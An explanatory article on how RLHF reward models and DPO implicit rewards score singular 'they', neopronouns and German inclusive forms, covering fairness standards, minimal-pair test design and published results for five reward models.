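# How reward models score gender-neutral and inclusive language

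## What is a reward model, and what is gender-neutral language?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that answer. AI developers use these numbers to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

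Gender-neutral language refers to a person without marking them as male or female. In English, this can mean using "they" instead of "he" or "she", choosing nouns such as "firefighter", or writing a sentence that needs no pronoun. Reward models can affect the use of such language because they score wording along with content. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this stage of training as largely about style, and training can treat the choice between "he" and "they" as a matter of style. If a reward model scores one slightly higher, it could shift many answers toward that word.

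### From a pair of answers to a score

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what happens at a first appointment with a new doctor. One answer is "The doctor will ask about your medical history, and then he will examine you." A second answer is identical except that it uses "they" instead of "he".

Lambert describes three steps for turning a language model into a chatbot. First, the developer trains the model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer that a person (or often another AI model) preferred, and trains a reward model on this preference data. Third, the developer trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

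A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small output layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. That number is a score for the whole answer, so it doesn't show how much the word "they" contributed. To measure that, a researcher has to score versions of the answer with and without "they" and subtract one score from the other.

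Subtraction is also how training works. The standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that people prefer answer 1 is the logistic function of the difference:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

For each labelled pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the label people chose. The loss is small when the model ranks the pair as people did and larger when it reverses the order.

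| Reward difference | Probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer | Odds | Loss if they do | Loss if they choose the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

If the two doctor answers get equal scores, the reward model predicts that labellers would be equally likely to pick either one. If the "they" version scores 0.5 higher, the model predicts that 62 labellers in 100 would pick it, and if it scores 2 higher, 88 would. Only the difference matters because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

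Say 100 labellers compare the doctor answers and 62 of them choose "they". The total loss is lowest when the reward difference equals the natural logarithm of 62/38, about 0.49. This difference depends only on how often people chose each answer, so it would be the same whether those 62 people had a slight preference or a strong one. Some developers try to account for the strength of the preference. For INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a high-ranking open reward model, they had GPT-4o judge how much better each chosen answer was and weighted the pairs accordingly.

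In real preference data, unlike in the doctor example, two chatbot answers tend to differ in length, facts and tone as well as in a pronoun, and the label records only which answer won. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns that the choice of pairs limits what a reward model can learn. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse patterns about format and refusals and miss finer distinctions. A reward model's preference for a pronoun could therefore come from labellers who noticed the pronoun, or from something else they liked in the answers that contained it.

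The percentages in the table apply only to a reward model that was trained with exactly this loss and fits its labels well. Published reward models differ in their training objectives, and their scores share no common unit. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) scored sentences that differed only in gendered wording, then averaged the size of the gap between "he" and "she" versions across occupations. The average gap was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. Under the formula, a gap of 26.975 would mean that people choose the lower-scoring sentence about once in 500 billion comparisons, which is absurd for a change of pronoun. The two models use different scales. ArmoRM, for instance, predicts 19 qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity, and blends them into one score. A gap of 0.5 can therefore be large for one model and trivial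 for another.

### The reward inside a trained chatbot

Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the policy itself on the preference pairs, so that the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Zephyr-β and Llama 3 Instruct both went through DPO. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) contrast RLHF, which scores new answers from the policy during training, with DPO, which uses a fixed set of comparisons.

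DPO still yields a score for any answer, which researchers call the implicit reward. It compares the trained model with the model it started from:

implicit reward = β × ln( probability of the answer under the trained model / probability of the answer under the starting model )

The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. Ovalle and colleagues studied models with β set to 0.1. The full derivation has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

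An implicit reward measures how training changed the probability of an answer, so it can favour an answer that the chatbot is still less likely to write. Suppose the starting model is eight times as likely to write the "he" answer about the doctor as the "they" answer, and after DPO it is four times as likely. The chatbot still writes "he" far more often, but its implicit reward favours "they" by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, because training moved probability towards "they".

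Ghazaryan and Dönmez evaluated 27 models, of which 16 are dedicated reward models. The other 11 are preference-trained policies, which they scored using the implicit reward.

### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Larger differences in reward lead to stronger adjustments.

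Best-of-N selection is applied when the model is used and leaves the policy unchanged. The system generates N answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so if the two doctor answers are the top candidates and differ only in the pronoun, the system returns the higher-scoring one whether the gap is 0.001 or 2. Lambert notes that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing on a query.

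Developers also use the scores to filter training data, a method called rejection sampling. They generate many answers per prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful implementations, according to Lambert), keep the highest-scoring ones, and train the policy on those. If the reward model consistently scored answers with "he" slightly higher, the filtered training set would contain more "he" than the policy's unfiltered answers.

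Developers can keep the best answer to each prompt, or they can pool all the answers and keep those with the highest scores. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four answers each, pooling picks two answers to one prompt and none to another. Pooling is a slightly awkward use of the scores because Bradley-Terry training compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare.

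### Gender-neutral forms in English

The Chicago Manual of Style, an American reference work for editors, distinguishes generic from specific singular "they" on its question-and-answer page *Pronouns*. Generic "they" refers to someone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, as in the doctor example. Specific "they" refers to a known person who uses that pronoun, as in "Alex is a surgeon, and they operate on Tuesdays."

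Generic "they" is old, but its standing in formal prose has changed recently. Language Log's *Non-binary "singular they" endorsed by Merriam-Webster* reproduces a note in which the dictionary publisher traces consistent singular use back to the late 1300s and compares it with "you", which also began as a plural. The *AP Stylebook*, which many American newsrooms follow, allowed it in 2017 only "in limited cases" where other wording would be clumsy, according to a guide from Appalachian State University. The American Psychological Association went further in 2019. Its manual was still the only one of the three main academic guides to endorse generic "they" fully in 2021, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Style Guide for Gender-Inclusive Writing*; the other two were Chicago's and the Modern Language Association's. Chicago followed with its 18th edition. CMOS Shop Talk's *Announcing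 The Chicago Manual of Style, 18th Edition* (2024) gives "someone forgot their coat" as an example of what is now acceptable even in formal writing, and extends the approval to cases where a writer has to conceal a person's identity.

Specific "they" is much newer than generic "they", but reference works accepted both at about the same time. Chicago recognised the specific use in 2017, seven years before it accepted the generic use in formal prose. Merriam-Webster added a nonbinary sense to its dictionary in September 2019, as Axios' *Merriam-Webster adds "they" as a nonbinary pronoun* (2019) reported. The American Psychological Association's advice covers both uses, according to Out's *The American Psychological Association has endorsed the use of the singular "they"* (2019). Writers still disagree about these uses. An unsympathetic City Journal article on Chicago's latest edition quotes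 its instruction that where a person is known to use "they", "this usage should be respected". The edition also accepts "themself", while noting that some people will prefer "themselves".

Neopronouns are newer third-person pronouns that people have coined or adopted to avoid both "he" and "she". Common sets are xe/xem and ze/hir. With "xe", the doctor's sentence would be "and then xe will examine you". Neopronouns are the least established of the gender-neutral English forms. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that rewrites "he" and "she" sentences with "they", and mentions "ze" only as an example of the alternative forms then emerging.

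Their system also shows that changing a pronoun rarely means changing only one word. "Her" becomes "their" in "this is her pen" but "them" in "this pen belongs to her". A verb must also agree with the new pronoun if the pronoun is its subject, so "when he grows up" becomes "when they grow up". The verb in the doctor example stays the same only because "will examine" has the same form after "he" and "they". In many other sentences, a reward model would be scoring a new verb form along with the new pronoun.

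Role nouns cause less trouble. Sun and colleagues list replacements such as "firefighter" for "fireman", "police officer" for "policeman" and "flight attendant" for "stewardess", most of which an English reader would not notice. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, add "chairperson" and "spouse". "Spouse" differs from the others because it avoids assuming that a marriage is between a husband and a wife.

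A writer can also rephrase a sentence so that it needs no gendered pronoun, as in "The doctor will ask about your medical history and then examine you." Chatbots sometimes do this unprompted. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering in longer texts, includes a message from someone whose partner wants to go skydiving. A GPT model retold it as the story of "an individual" and "their partner". In another case, a Gemini model called a person ordering a gift for a husband "the customer". Neither message stated the writer's gender, and the models did not add one.

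### Languages with grammatical gender

Rephrasing is harder in a language such as German, where nouns, articles and adjectives carry gender. A male doctor is "der Arzt" and a female doctor "die Ärztin", and the masculine has traditionally doubled as the general form. Swapping a pronoun does little good when the noun and its article already mark gender. Writers can choose a noun that does not refer to a man or a woman in particular, for instance "das ärztliche Personal" (the medical staff) for "die Ärzte" (the doctors). Alternatively they can change the noun itself, and German has several competing ways to do so. Bartl and colleagues tested these forms of the word for "academics":

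| Form | Example | Whom it is meant to include |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Akademiker | Men, or everyone by tradition |
| Feminine | Akademikerinnen | Women |
| Paired, in either order | Akademikerinnen und Akademiker | Women and men |
| Capital I | AkademikerInnen | Women and men |
| Colon | Akademiker:innen | Women, men and nonbinary people |
| Gender star | Akademiker*innen | Women, men and nonbinary people |
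| Underscore | Akademiker_innen | Women, men and nonbinary people |

The paired form is ordinary German but long. The star, colon and underscore put a symbol inside a word, which conventional spelling does not do, and German speakers still argue about them. These forms are also easier to use in the plural, because singular articles mark gender. Bartl and colleagues kept their German test sentences plural for this reason.

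## What would fair scoring be, and how is it measured?

A reward model that scores "they" above "he" may be biased or may be doing its job, depending on the sentence and on what fairness is supposed to mean. At least four standards could apply to gendered and non-standard wording:

| Standard | Example | Fair result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | A doctor of unknown gender is "he" in one answer and "she" in the other | Both answers score the same |
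| Neutral when unknown | The same doctor is "he" in one answer and "they" in the other | "They" scores higher |
| Stated pronoun | Alex goes by "they", and one answer uses "she" | "They" scores higher |
| User's own usage | A user writes in a dialect, and one answer uses that dialect | The user's dialect scores higher |

### Equal scores for equally valid wordings

Two answers that are equally correct and differ only in gender should get the same score. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, describe this idea as counterfactual fairness, which requires a model's output to stay the same when a sentence changes only in the group it mentions. Group fairness instead compares a model's performance on different sets of sentences, such as those with female names and those with male names. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, apply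 the counterfactual idea to quality estimation metrics, which are models that score a translation without comparing it to a reference translation. They argue that the masculine and feminine translations should get equal scores when the English source gives no clue to a person's gender.

The main objection is that equal treatment is sometimes wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men, so a model that doesn't distinguish men from women gets the law wrong. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that the paper reviews, 32 rest on treating groups alike. A scorer that gave "he" and "she" equal scores in every sentence would look perfect on such a benchmark, but it would wrongly score them equally when the pronoun refers to somebody's mother.

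The standard covers only wordings that are equally valid in their context. Wang and colleagues build the same limit into their tests, where half the questions call for a distinction between groups and half call for equal treatment, so a model can't do well by always or never drawing distinctions. Current models do poorly on such tests, though *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they may have the ability but be answering an easier question instead of the hard one.

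### A higher score for neutral wording when gender is unknown

"He" adds a guess about the doctor's gender that "they" avoids. *He, (S)he/She, and They* (2021) cites research from the 1970s and 1980s showing that supposedly generic masculine words were not gender neutral in practice. The American Psychological Association's manual, as Appalachian State University quotes it, recommends "they" wherever gender is "unknown or irrelevant to the context".

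However, a bonus for neutrality could reward worse writing. "They" can leave a reader unsure whether one person or several are meant, and some neutral rephrasings are stiff. The AP's "limited cases" rule reflects that worry. Zaranis and colleagues' version of the standard partly addresses it. They hold that a neutral translation should score above a gendered one when the source leaves gender open, but they accept equal scores as the minimum. A developer who doubts that neutral wording deserves a bonus can still agree that it shouldn't be penalized. The comparison is also between answers of otherwise equal quality, so a clumsy neutral sentence can still score below a good gendered one.

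This standard depends on a value judgment, unlike a question about the draft. Wang and colleagues separate descriptive tests, which have a reasonably objective answer, from normative tests, whose designers must state the values they are applying. People who disagree with those values can reasonably reject the test.

### A higher score for the pronoun a person has stated

The three main academic style guides all advise writers to use a person's own pronoun, according to Indiana University Libraries. Dembroff and Wodak (2018), in *He/She/They/Ze*, give a moral argument for doing so. Their first example is the Australian politician Mark Latham, who publicly called Catherine McGregor, a transgender woman and senior military officer, "he". They give four reasons why this was wrong: it expressed disrespect, it implied that others could exclude her from things meant for women, it made it harder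 for people to interpret her conduct as she intended, and it reinforced the ideas behind the first three harms. They argue that enough of these reasons also apply to Angel Haze, a rapper who identifies as neither a man nor a woman, to make it wrong to call Haze "he" or "she".

The objection Dembroff and Wodak consider most important is that speakers may use pronouns that accurately reflect a person's gender, and everyone is either a man or a woman, so "he" or "she" must be accurate for Haze. They deny both premises. Intersex conditions mean that biology does not sort everyone into two groups, and in their view misgendering is wrong because of its social and psychological effects, which do not depend on a person's chromosomes. The argument about effects will not persuade someone who thinks pronouns should track biological sex, and Dembroff and Wodak acknowledge that some people would accept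 calling McGregor "he".

Dembroff and Wodak also defend a far more radical position, that English speakers should stop using gendered pronouns for anyone. One of their arguments is about privacy, since gendered pronouns can force people either to disclose their gender identity or to deceive others. Their position would extend the preference for neutral wording to people whose gender is known, and it would conflict with the stated-pronoun standard whenever a woman asks for "she". They allow, though, that a speaker may in special circumstances have a duty to call a transgender woman "she". Scientific American's *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns* opposes a similar proposal, which Saguy, Williams and colleagues defend as a longer-term goal in *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*.

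### A higher score for the user's own usage

A chatbot could also follow the language of the person it is answering. If a user writes German with the gender star, or calls a friend "xe", an answer that silently changes those forms implies that the user made a mistake. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studies the same issue for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. It cites interviews in which speakers describe the frustration of switching to mainstream English to get better results from language technology.

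However, Mire and colleagues also cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. They respond that speakers differ and should decide for themselves how such systems talk. This makes automatically mirroring a user's language hard to defend, but a reward model still should not penalise a user's own forms when the user wants them.

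The standards can conflict within a single exchange. Suppose a user writes, "Sam uses they/them, but he never answers email. How should I reach him?" "Try calling them" should score higher if the standard is to use Sam's stated pronoun, but "Try calling him" should score higher if the standard is to match the user's usage.

### How a minimal-pair test works

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the feature under test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez took theirs from WinoGender, a set of English sentence templates covering 60 occupations. Their procedure has six steps:

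1. Take a sentence that works with any of the pronouns, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash", and make versions with "she" and "they".
2. Cut each version just before the pronoun. The shared first part becomes the prompt, and "he could pay with cash" or "they could pay with cash" becomes the answer.
3. Place every version in the same template (the fixed text around a test sentence) and score it with the reward model.
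4. For each pair, subtract one score from the other, or simply record which is higher.
5. Repeat with other sentences. Four per occupation give 240 pairs for each comparison: "they" against "he", "they" against "she", and "she" against "he".
6. Estimate the uncertainty by drawing 240 pairs at random from the original 240, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

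Nobody has labelled either answer in these pairs as the better one, so the test can show that a model prefers one answer but not whether that preference is a mistake. Testing the stated-pronoun standard requires an extra sentence that gives the person's pronoun, which makes one version correct and the other wrong. For the user's-usage standard, Mire and colleagues kept a prompt in African American Language fixed and compared the same answer in that dialect and in mainstream English. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) instead kept the answer fixed, varied a prefix that named an identity such as "woman", and reported how often one prefix outscored another.

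### Turning scores into a measure

In an invented test of 240 pairs, the neutral answer wins 90 times, by 0.8 each time, and loses 150 times, by 0.4 each time.

The mean score margin is the average of the neutral score minus the gendered score:

(90 × 0.8 − 150 × 0.4) / 240 = 0.05

The directional log-odds is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses:

ln(90 / 150) = −0.51

Zero would mean that each form wins half the time. With 240 pairs, the 95% interval is about −0.77 to −0.25, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

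The margin is positive and the log-odds is negative because the neutral form scores lower more often than it scores higher, but the gap is larger when it scores higher. The log-odds is the better guide for best-of-N selection, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap, which matters in reinforcement learning.

If a developer multiplied every score by 100, every ranking would stay the same and only one of these three measures would change:

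| Measure | Original scores | Scores multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score margin | 0.05 | 5 |
| Directional log-odds | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Paired Cohen's d | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Margins can therefore be used to compare sentences within one reward model, but not to rank different models. Log-odds can be compared between models that scored the same pairs. Both measures can hide opposite preferences. If a model scores "she" higher for nurses and "he" higher for surgeons, the two preferences may cancel out, so a researcher has to look at each occupation separately.

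The paired form of Cohen's d, an effect size, is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*). In the example, d is 0.05 / 0.58, or about 0.09. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d as a signal-to-noise measure equal to the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Researchers use t to judge whether an average difference could be due to chance. Here t is about 1.3. Four times as many similar pairs would double t but not change d.

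Because d has no units, we can compare it across reward models. A large d may still reflect a tiny preference that hardly varies. If "they" always scored about 0.01 lower, give or take 0.005, d would be −2. Comparing d between datasets is also risky, since more varied texts usually produce more varied differences and a d closer to zero.

Zaranis and colleagues use a score ratio, dividing the neutral score by the gendered one or the feminine score by the masculine one. A ratio of 1 means equal scores. This suits translation metrics with a fixed, positive range, but it fails for most reward models. Scores of 0.80 and 0.82 give a ratio of 0.976. Adding 10 to both, which makes no difference to a reward model's predictions, moves the ratio to 0.998. Negative scores can reverse the ratio's meaning. If "they" scores −2 and "he" scores −1, the ratio is 2, although "they" scored lower.

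When one form is correct, researchers can calculate an error rate for each group, such as the share of cases about women in which the scorer fails to rank the correct form first. Error rates don't depend on the scale of the scores, so researchers can use them to compare models as well as groups. Dividing one group's rate by another's measures disparity, but it doesn't show how common errors are. Rates of 20% and 5% give a ratio of 4, and so do rates of 4% and 1%.

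A scorer that cannot tell the forms apart can also produce an even ratio. Zaranis and colleagues used the language model Mistral 7B to grade translations where the preceding sentence made the person's gender clear. It gave the right and wrong forms the same score in 85% of cases. Because they counted ties as errors, its error rate was 88%, but it made errors only 1.22 times as often for women as for men. GPT-4o's error rate was half as high, but it made errors 2.64 times as often for women as for men.

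The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Czarnowska and colleagues drew on 146 papers about bias in language technology and tested many of the papers' metrics on the same models. The metrics gave different results, which the researchers traced to choices such as which groups to compare and how. Someone studying "he", "she", "they" and "xe" could compare every pair of pronouns, compare each with "he", or report the range of scores across all four.

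### What else can move a score

Switching to "they" often changes the verb form too, and that change can affect the score by itself. In 34 of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's 240 pairs, "was" becomes "were", and some reward models scored those pairs differently from the rest.

The pronoun's grammatical role also matters. *WinoPron* (2024), which revises the WinoGender sentences, tested how SpanBERT, an older language model, matched pronouns to people. The large version linked "they" too rarely to accountants and plumbers but linked "their" too readily to advisers and bakers. A test that used only "they" or only "their" would miss one of these errors.

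Length is known to affect reward models' scores, and some inclusive forms, such as the German paired form, are longer. Researchers can compare variants of equal length, or estimate the effect of length and adjust the result for it. Length is not much of a problem with single English pronouns. For example, the three WinoGender versions had the same number of tokens for the tested models.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "They" is very common in training text and "xem" is rare, so a low score for "xem" might reflect the word's rarity more than its connection to gender. Testing an equally rare word unrelated to gender would help separate the two explanations, though the penalty for somebody who uses "xe" is the same either way. Implicit rewards partly correct for rarity because they divide by the answer's probability under the starting model.

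Unnatural prompts are a more serious threat. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) tested six open language models with prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache. The prompts varied in whether they asked for "the gendered pronoun" or "the word" that came to mind, and in whether they gave an instruction or a sentence to complete. The more a prompt resembled a test of gender bias, the more probability the models gave to "they" and the less to "he". On a scale from 0 (no change in pronoun probabilities) to 1 (completely different), the shift averaged about 0.5 for most models. Small edits to prompts from earlier studies often changed the pattern of bias and sometimes reversed it.

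Gao and Kreiss measured which pronouns models would write, so their results do not directly apply to reward scores. But reward-model tests also use unusual prompts. WinoGender's sentence fragments don't much resemble a conversation with a chatbot, and adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed many of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results. Mire and colleagues had to score one set of human-written texts with an empty prompt, and list the unknown effect of doing so as a limitation.

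A reward model can give identical inputs slightly different scores, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the rounding can change with the number of texts processed at once (the batch size). This hardly matters when two answers' scores are far apart, but a pronoun may change the score so little that rounding decides which answer wins. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored the same pairs again with a different batch size, up to a fifth of the pronoun comparisons flipped for some models. Exact ties also need a rule. Ghazaryan and Dönmez count a tie as a win for the second form in the comparison, so a model with many ties would appear to prefer whichever form the researcher listed second.

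## Do English reward models prefer "they" to "he" or "she"?

Some do, but for several models the preference depends on whether the prompt includes an instruction. In the most direct test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran WinoGender on five reward models. When the prompt was only the start of a sentence, two models usually scored "they" below "he", and one strongly favoured "they". When the instruction "Complete the following sentence" came first, all five scored "they" above both "he" and "she" more often than not, though one only barely.

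### Five models and two prompts

Ghazaryan and Dönmez chose five reward models that other developers regard as good. All five score well on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher. Two of them, Skywork-8B and ArmoRM-8B, had the most downloads of any dedicated reward model in the study. The five range from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

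In half of the 240 test sentences, the pronoun refers to the person with the occupation, and in the other half it refers to someone else, such as a customer. The sentences don't specify that person's gender, so under the "neutral when unknown" standard, "they" should score higher than "he" or "she", or at least no lower.

The published results are directional log-odds. A log-odds of x means that "they" won a fraction 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) of the pairs, so −0.693 means it won 33%. The table gives both the log-odds and the percentage.

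| Model | "They" against "he", no instruction | "They" against "he", with instruction | "They" against "she", no instruction | "They" against "she", with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | −0.371 (41%) | 0.285 (57%) | 0.302 (58%) | 0.565 (64%) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.268 (57%) | 0.475 (62%) | 0.134 (53%) | 0.637 (65%) |
| INF-ORM-70B | −0.693 (33%) | 0.201 (55%) | −0.371 (41%) | 0.050 (51%) |
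| InternLM2-7B | 0.134 (53%) | 1.012 (73%) | −0.067 (48%) | 0.565 (64%) |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 1.802 (86%) | 1.908 (87%) | 1.580 (83%) | 1.033 (74%) |

A model with no preference would score between 44% and 56% about 95 times in 100, so several of these results show no clear preference, including those for InternLM2 without the instruction and INF-ORM with it. The true range is probably a little wider because the four sentences about each occupation are similar.

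Without the instruction, Skywork tended to rank "he" first, "they" second and "she" last. INF-ORM put "they" last, and Eurus put it first by a wide margin. The results for Skywork and INF-ORM, the two models that ranked "they" below "he", are not independent, because INF-ORM's developers built its training set from Skywork's preference data.

The instruction moved nine of the ten comparisons towards "they". INF-ORM scored "they" above "he" in 132 pairs, up from 80. The exception was Eurus's preference for "they" over "she", which fell from 83% to 74%.

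### Which prompt is the better guide?

The results with the instruction are probably more reliable. Without it, the prompt is a fragment such as "The technician told the customer that". A sensible chatbot might ask what the user wanted, in which case both completions are poor answers and their scores are weak evidence about pronoun preference.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also ran tests that had right answers, and the results support that reading. In one, the model had to score the more pleasant of two situations higher. The original prompt was "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", and the answer to be scored was a description of the situation. On the easier half of the test, the five models got between 42% and 59% of pairs right. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, they got between 69% and 79%. On a test of everyday morality, INF-ORM's accuracy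 rose from 39% to 99.6% after a similar change. The models could evidently make these distinctions, but did so much less reliably when the prompt made no sense.

The instruction may also make the prompt look more like a test, and Gao and Kreiss found that such cues favour "they" in generated text, so this doesn't prove that the instruction reveals a model's underlying preference about "they". Two prompts are also a very small sample, and the results for an ordinary conversation could differ from both.

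### Does "they" do better against "she" than against "he"?

Ghazaryan and Dönmez summarise the neutral comparisons with a measure they call neutrality disparity:

neutrality disparity = ln( share of pairs in which "they" beats "she" / share in which "they" beats "he" )

For Skywork without the instruction, "they" beat "she" in 57.5% of pairs and "he" in 40.8%, so it won about 1.4 times as often against "she" as against "he". The natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.342, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.50, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The log ratio is smaller for INF-ORM, at 0.203, and close to zero for the other three models.

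The name is a bit misleading, because a disparity of zero doesn't mean a model is neutral about "they". Eurus has a disparity of only −0.035, yet it favoured "they" in more than four-fifths of pairs against either pronoun. A model that almost always scored "they" lower would also get zero if it did so equally often against "he" and "she".

Much of Skywork's disparity probably reflects its preference for "he" over "she". It scored "he" higher in 73% of pairs, so "they" can outscore "she" more easily than it can outscore "he". With the instruction, that figure fell to 61%, and the log-odds in the table imply that the neutrality disparity also fell, to about 0.11.

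### How much of the result is noise or grammar?

In the 34 pairs where "they" also turns "was" into "were", three models preferred "they" to "she" more often than in the rest:

| Model | "They were" beats "she was" | "They" beats "she" in the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 76% | 54% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 71% | 50% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 59% | 38% |

Changing the verb inflated the apparent preference for "they". Leaving those pairs out lowers each model's overall figure by only about three points, but that is enough to affect the closer results. ArmoRM's slight preference for "they" over "she" disappears, and Skywork's 54% is within the range chance could produce. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that this comparison partly measures verb agreement.

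The prompt affects pronoun choice more than the verb does. Adding the instruction reversed between 9% and 32% of individual pronoun decisions, depending on the model, including decisions between "he" and "she". WinoGender was the most sensitive to the prompt of the study's bias tests.

Some of those reversals are probably rounding noise. Re-scoring identical text flipped between 2% and 20% of decisions, most often for InternLM2, ArmoRM and Eurus. If 48 of 240 decisions (20%) flipped at random in both directions, the overall percentage would typically move by about three points and seldom by more than six. Noise of that size could explain the difference between InternLM2's 48% and 53%, but it is far too small to explain Eurus's 86% or InternLM2's rise from 53% to 73% when the instruction was added.

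Exact ties hardly affect these results, since they made up at most two of the 240 pairs in any comparison involving "they".

In a sentence about a technician and a customer, "they" could mean both people, and re-scoring would not remove that ambiguity. A reward model might therefore give "they" a low score because the sentence is unclear rather than because of gender. Sentences that mention only one person would help to separate these explanations. The test also leaves out stated pronouns and neopronouns.

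### The other 22 models

For the other 22 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez report only the comparison between "she" and "he". BTRM-Qwen2-7B scored "he" higher in 78% of pairs, while Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM scored "she" higher in 77%. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, six leaned towards "he", four towards "she" and six towards neither. The researchers take this variation as a sign that the direction of a model's preference depends largely on the individual training run.

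These figures can't replace the missing results on "they". INF-ORM scored "he" and "she" almost equally without the instruction, but it still scored "they" below both.

A model that splits evenly between "he" and "she" can still favour gender stereotypes. The study also used StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and irrelevant continuations. ArmoRM was almost perfectly balanced on WinoGender, but it favoured the stereotypical continuation in about two-thirds of StereoSet's gender pairs, the strongest such preference among the five models.

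### A debiased model and its side effect

The developers of OffsetBias-8B, one of the 22 models, set out to remove biases. The model split almost evenly between "he" and "she", and it favoured each in the same number of occupations. It also avoided racial and religious stereotypes more than any other model with a high benchmark score. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that efforts to remove one kind of bias can also reduce others.

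Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) designed the debiasing in *OffsetBias* to target six biases unrelated to gender in models that evaluate answers, such as a preference for long answers or specific-sounding details. They made 8,504 training pairs in which the worse answer had an appealing style but contained a serious error. To build the reward model, they trained an intermediate model on these pairs and some of an existing reward model's original data, then merged the two models' weights.

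A fair test of the carry-over idea would compare the existing model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, with the merged model, OffsetBias-8B, on the same sentences. FsfairX is not among the 27 models, so it is unclear whether OffsetBias-8B's balance was there before the debiasing.

OffsetBias-8B avoided stereotypes, but in 69% of pairs it also scored an irrelevant sentence higher than a stereotypical one that followed from the context. Four of the five closely studied models favoured the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. In best-of-N selection, a model like OffsetBias-8B could choose an irrelevant answer over a relevant one.

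It is less clear that debiasing caused this. One of the six habits that Park and colleagues trained against was a preference for answers that continue the user's text instead of following an instruction. StereoSet without an instruction rewards that habit. InternLM2-7B also favoured irrelevant sentences in 56% of pairs without an instruction, but in only about 13% once the prompt asked it to continue the text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tried the second prompt only on their five main models, so OffsetBias-8B, which was not among them, might have improved in the same way.

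There are no published scores for "they" from OffsetBias-8B, which leaves open whether debiasing of this kind helps or hurts neutral wording.

### Are better reward models less biased?

A developer choosing a reward model will often look at its benchmark score. That score is a reasonable guide to some social judgments. Across the 24 models with published RewardBench results, it had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on tests of safety and morality. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.)

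The correlation for the size of the bias between "he" and "she" was −0.09. Among the 13 dedicated reward models it was −0.27, which could also easily be chance. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate link in either direction. It found no sign of a strong one, so choosing the top-ranked model is not a way to avoid gender bias.

The figures for "they" hint at something different. With the instruction, the five models' preference for "they" over "he" rises steadily as the benchmark score falls:

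| Model | RewardBench score | "They" beats "he" |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 55% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 57% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 73% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 87% |

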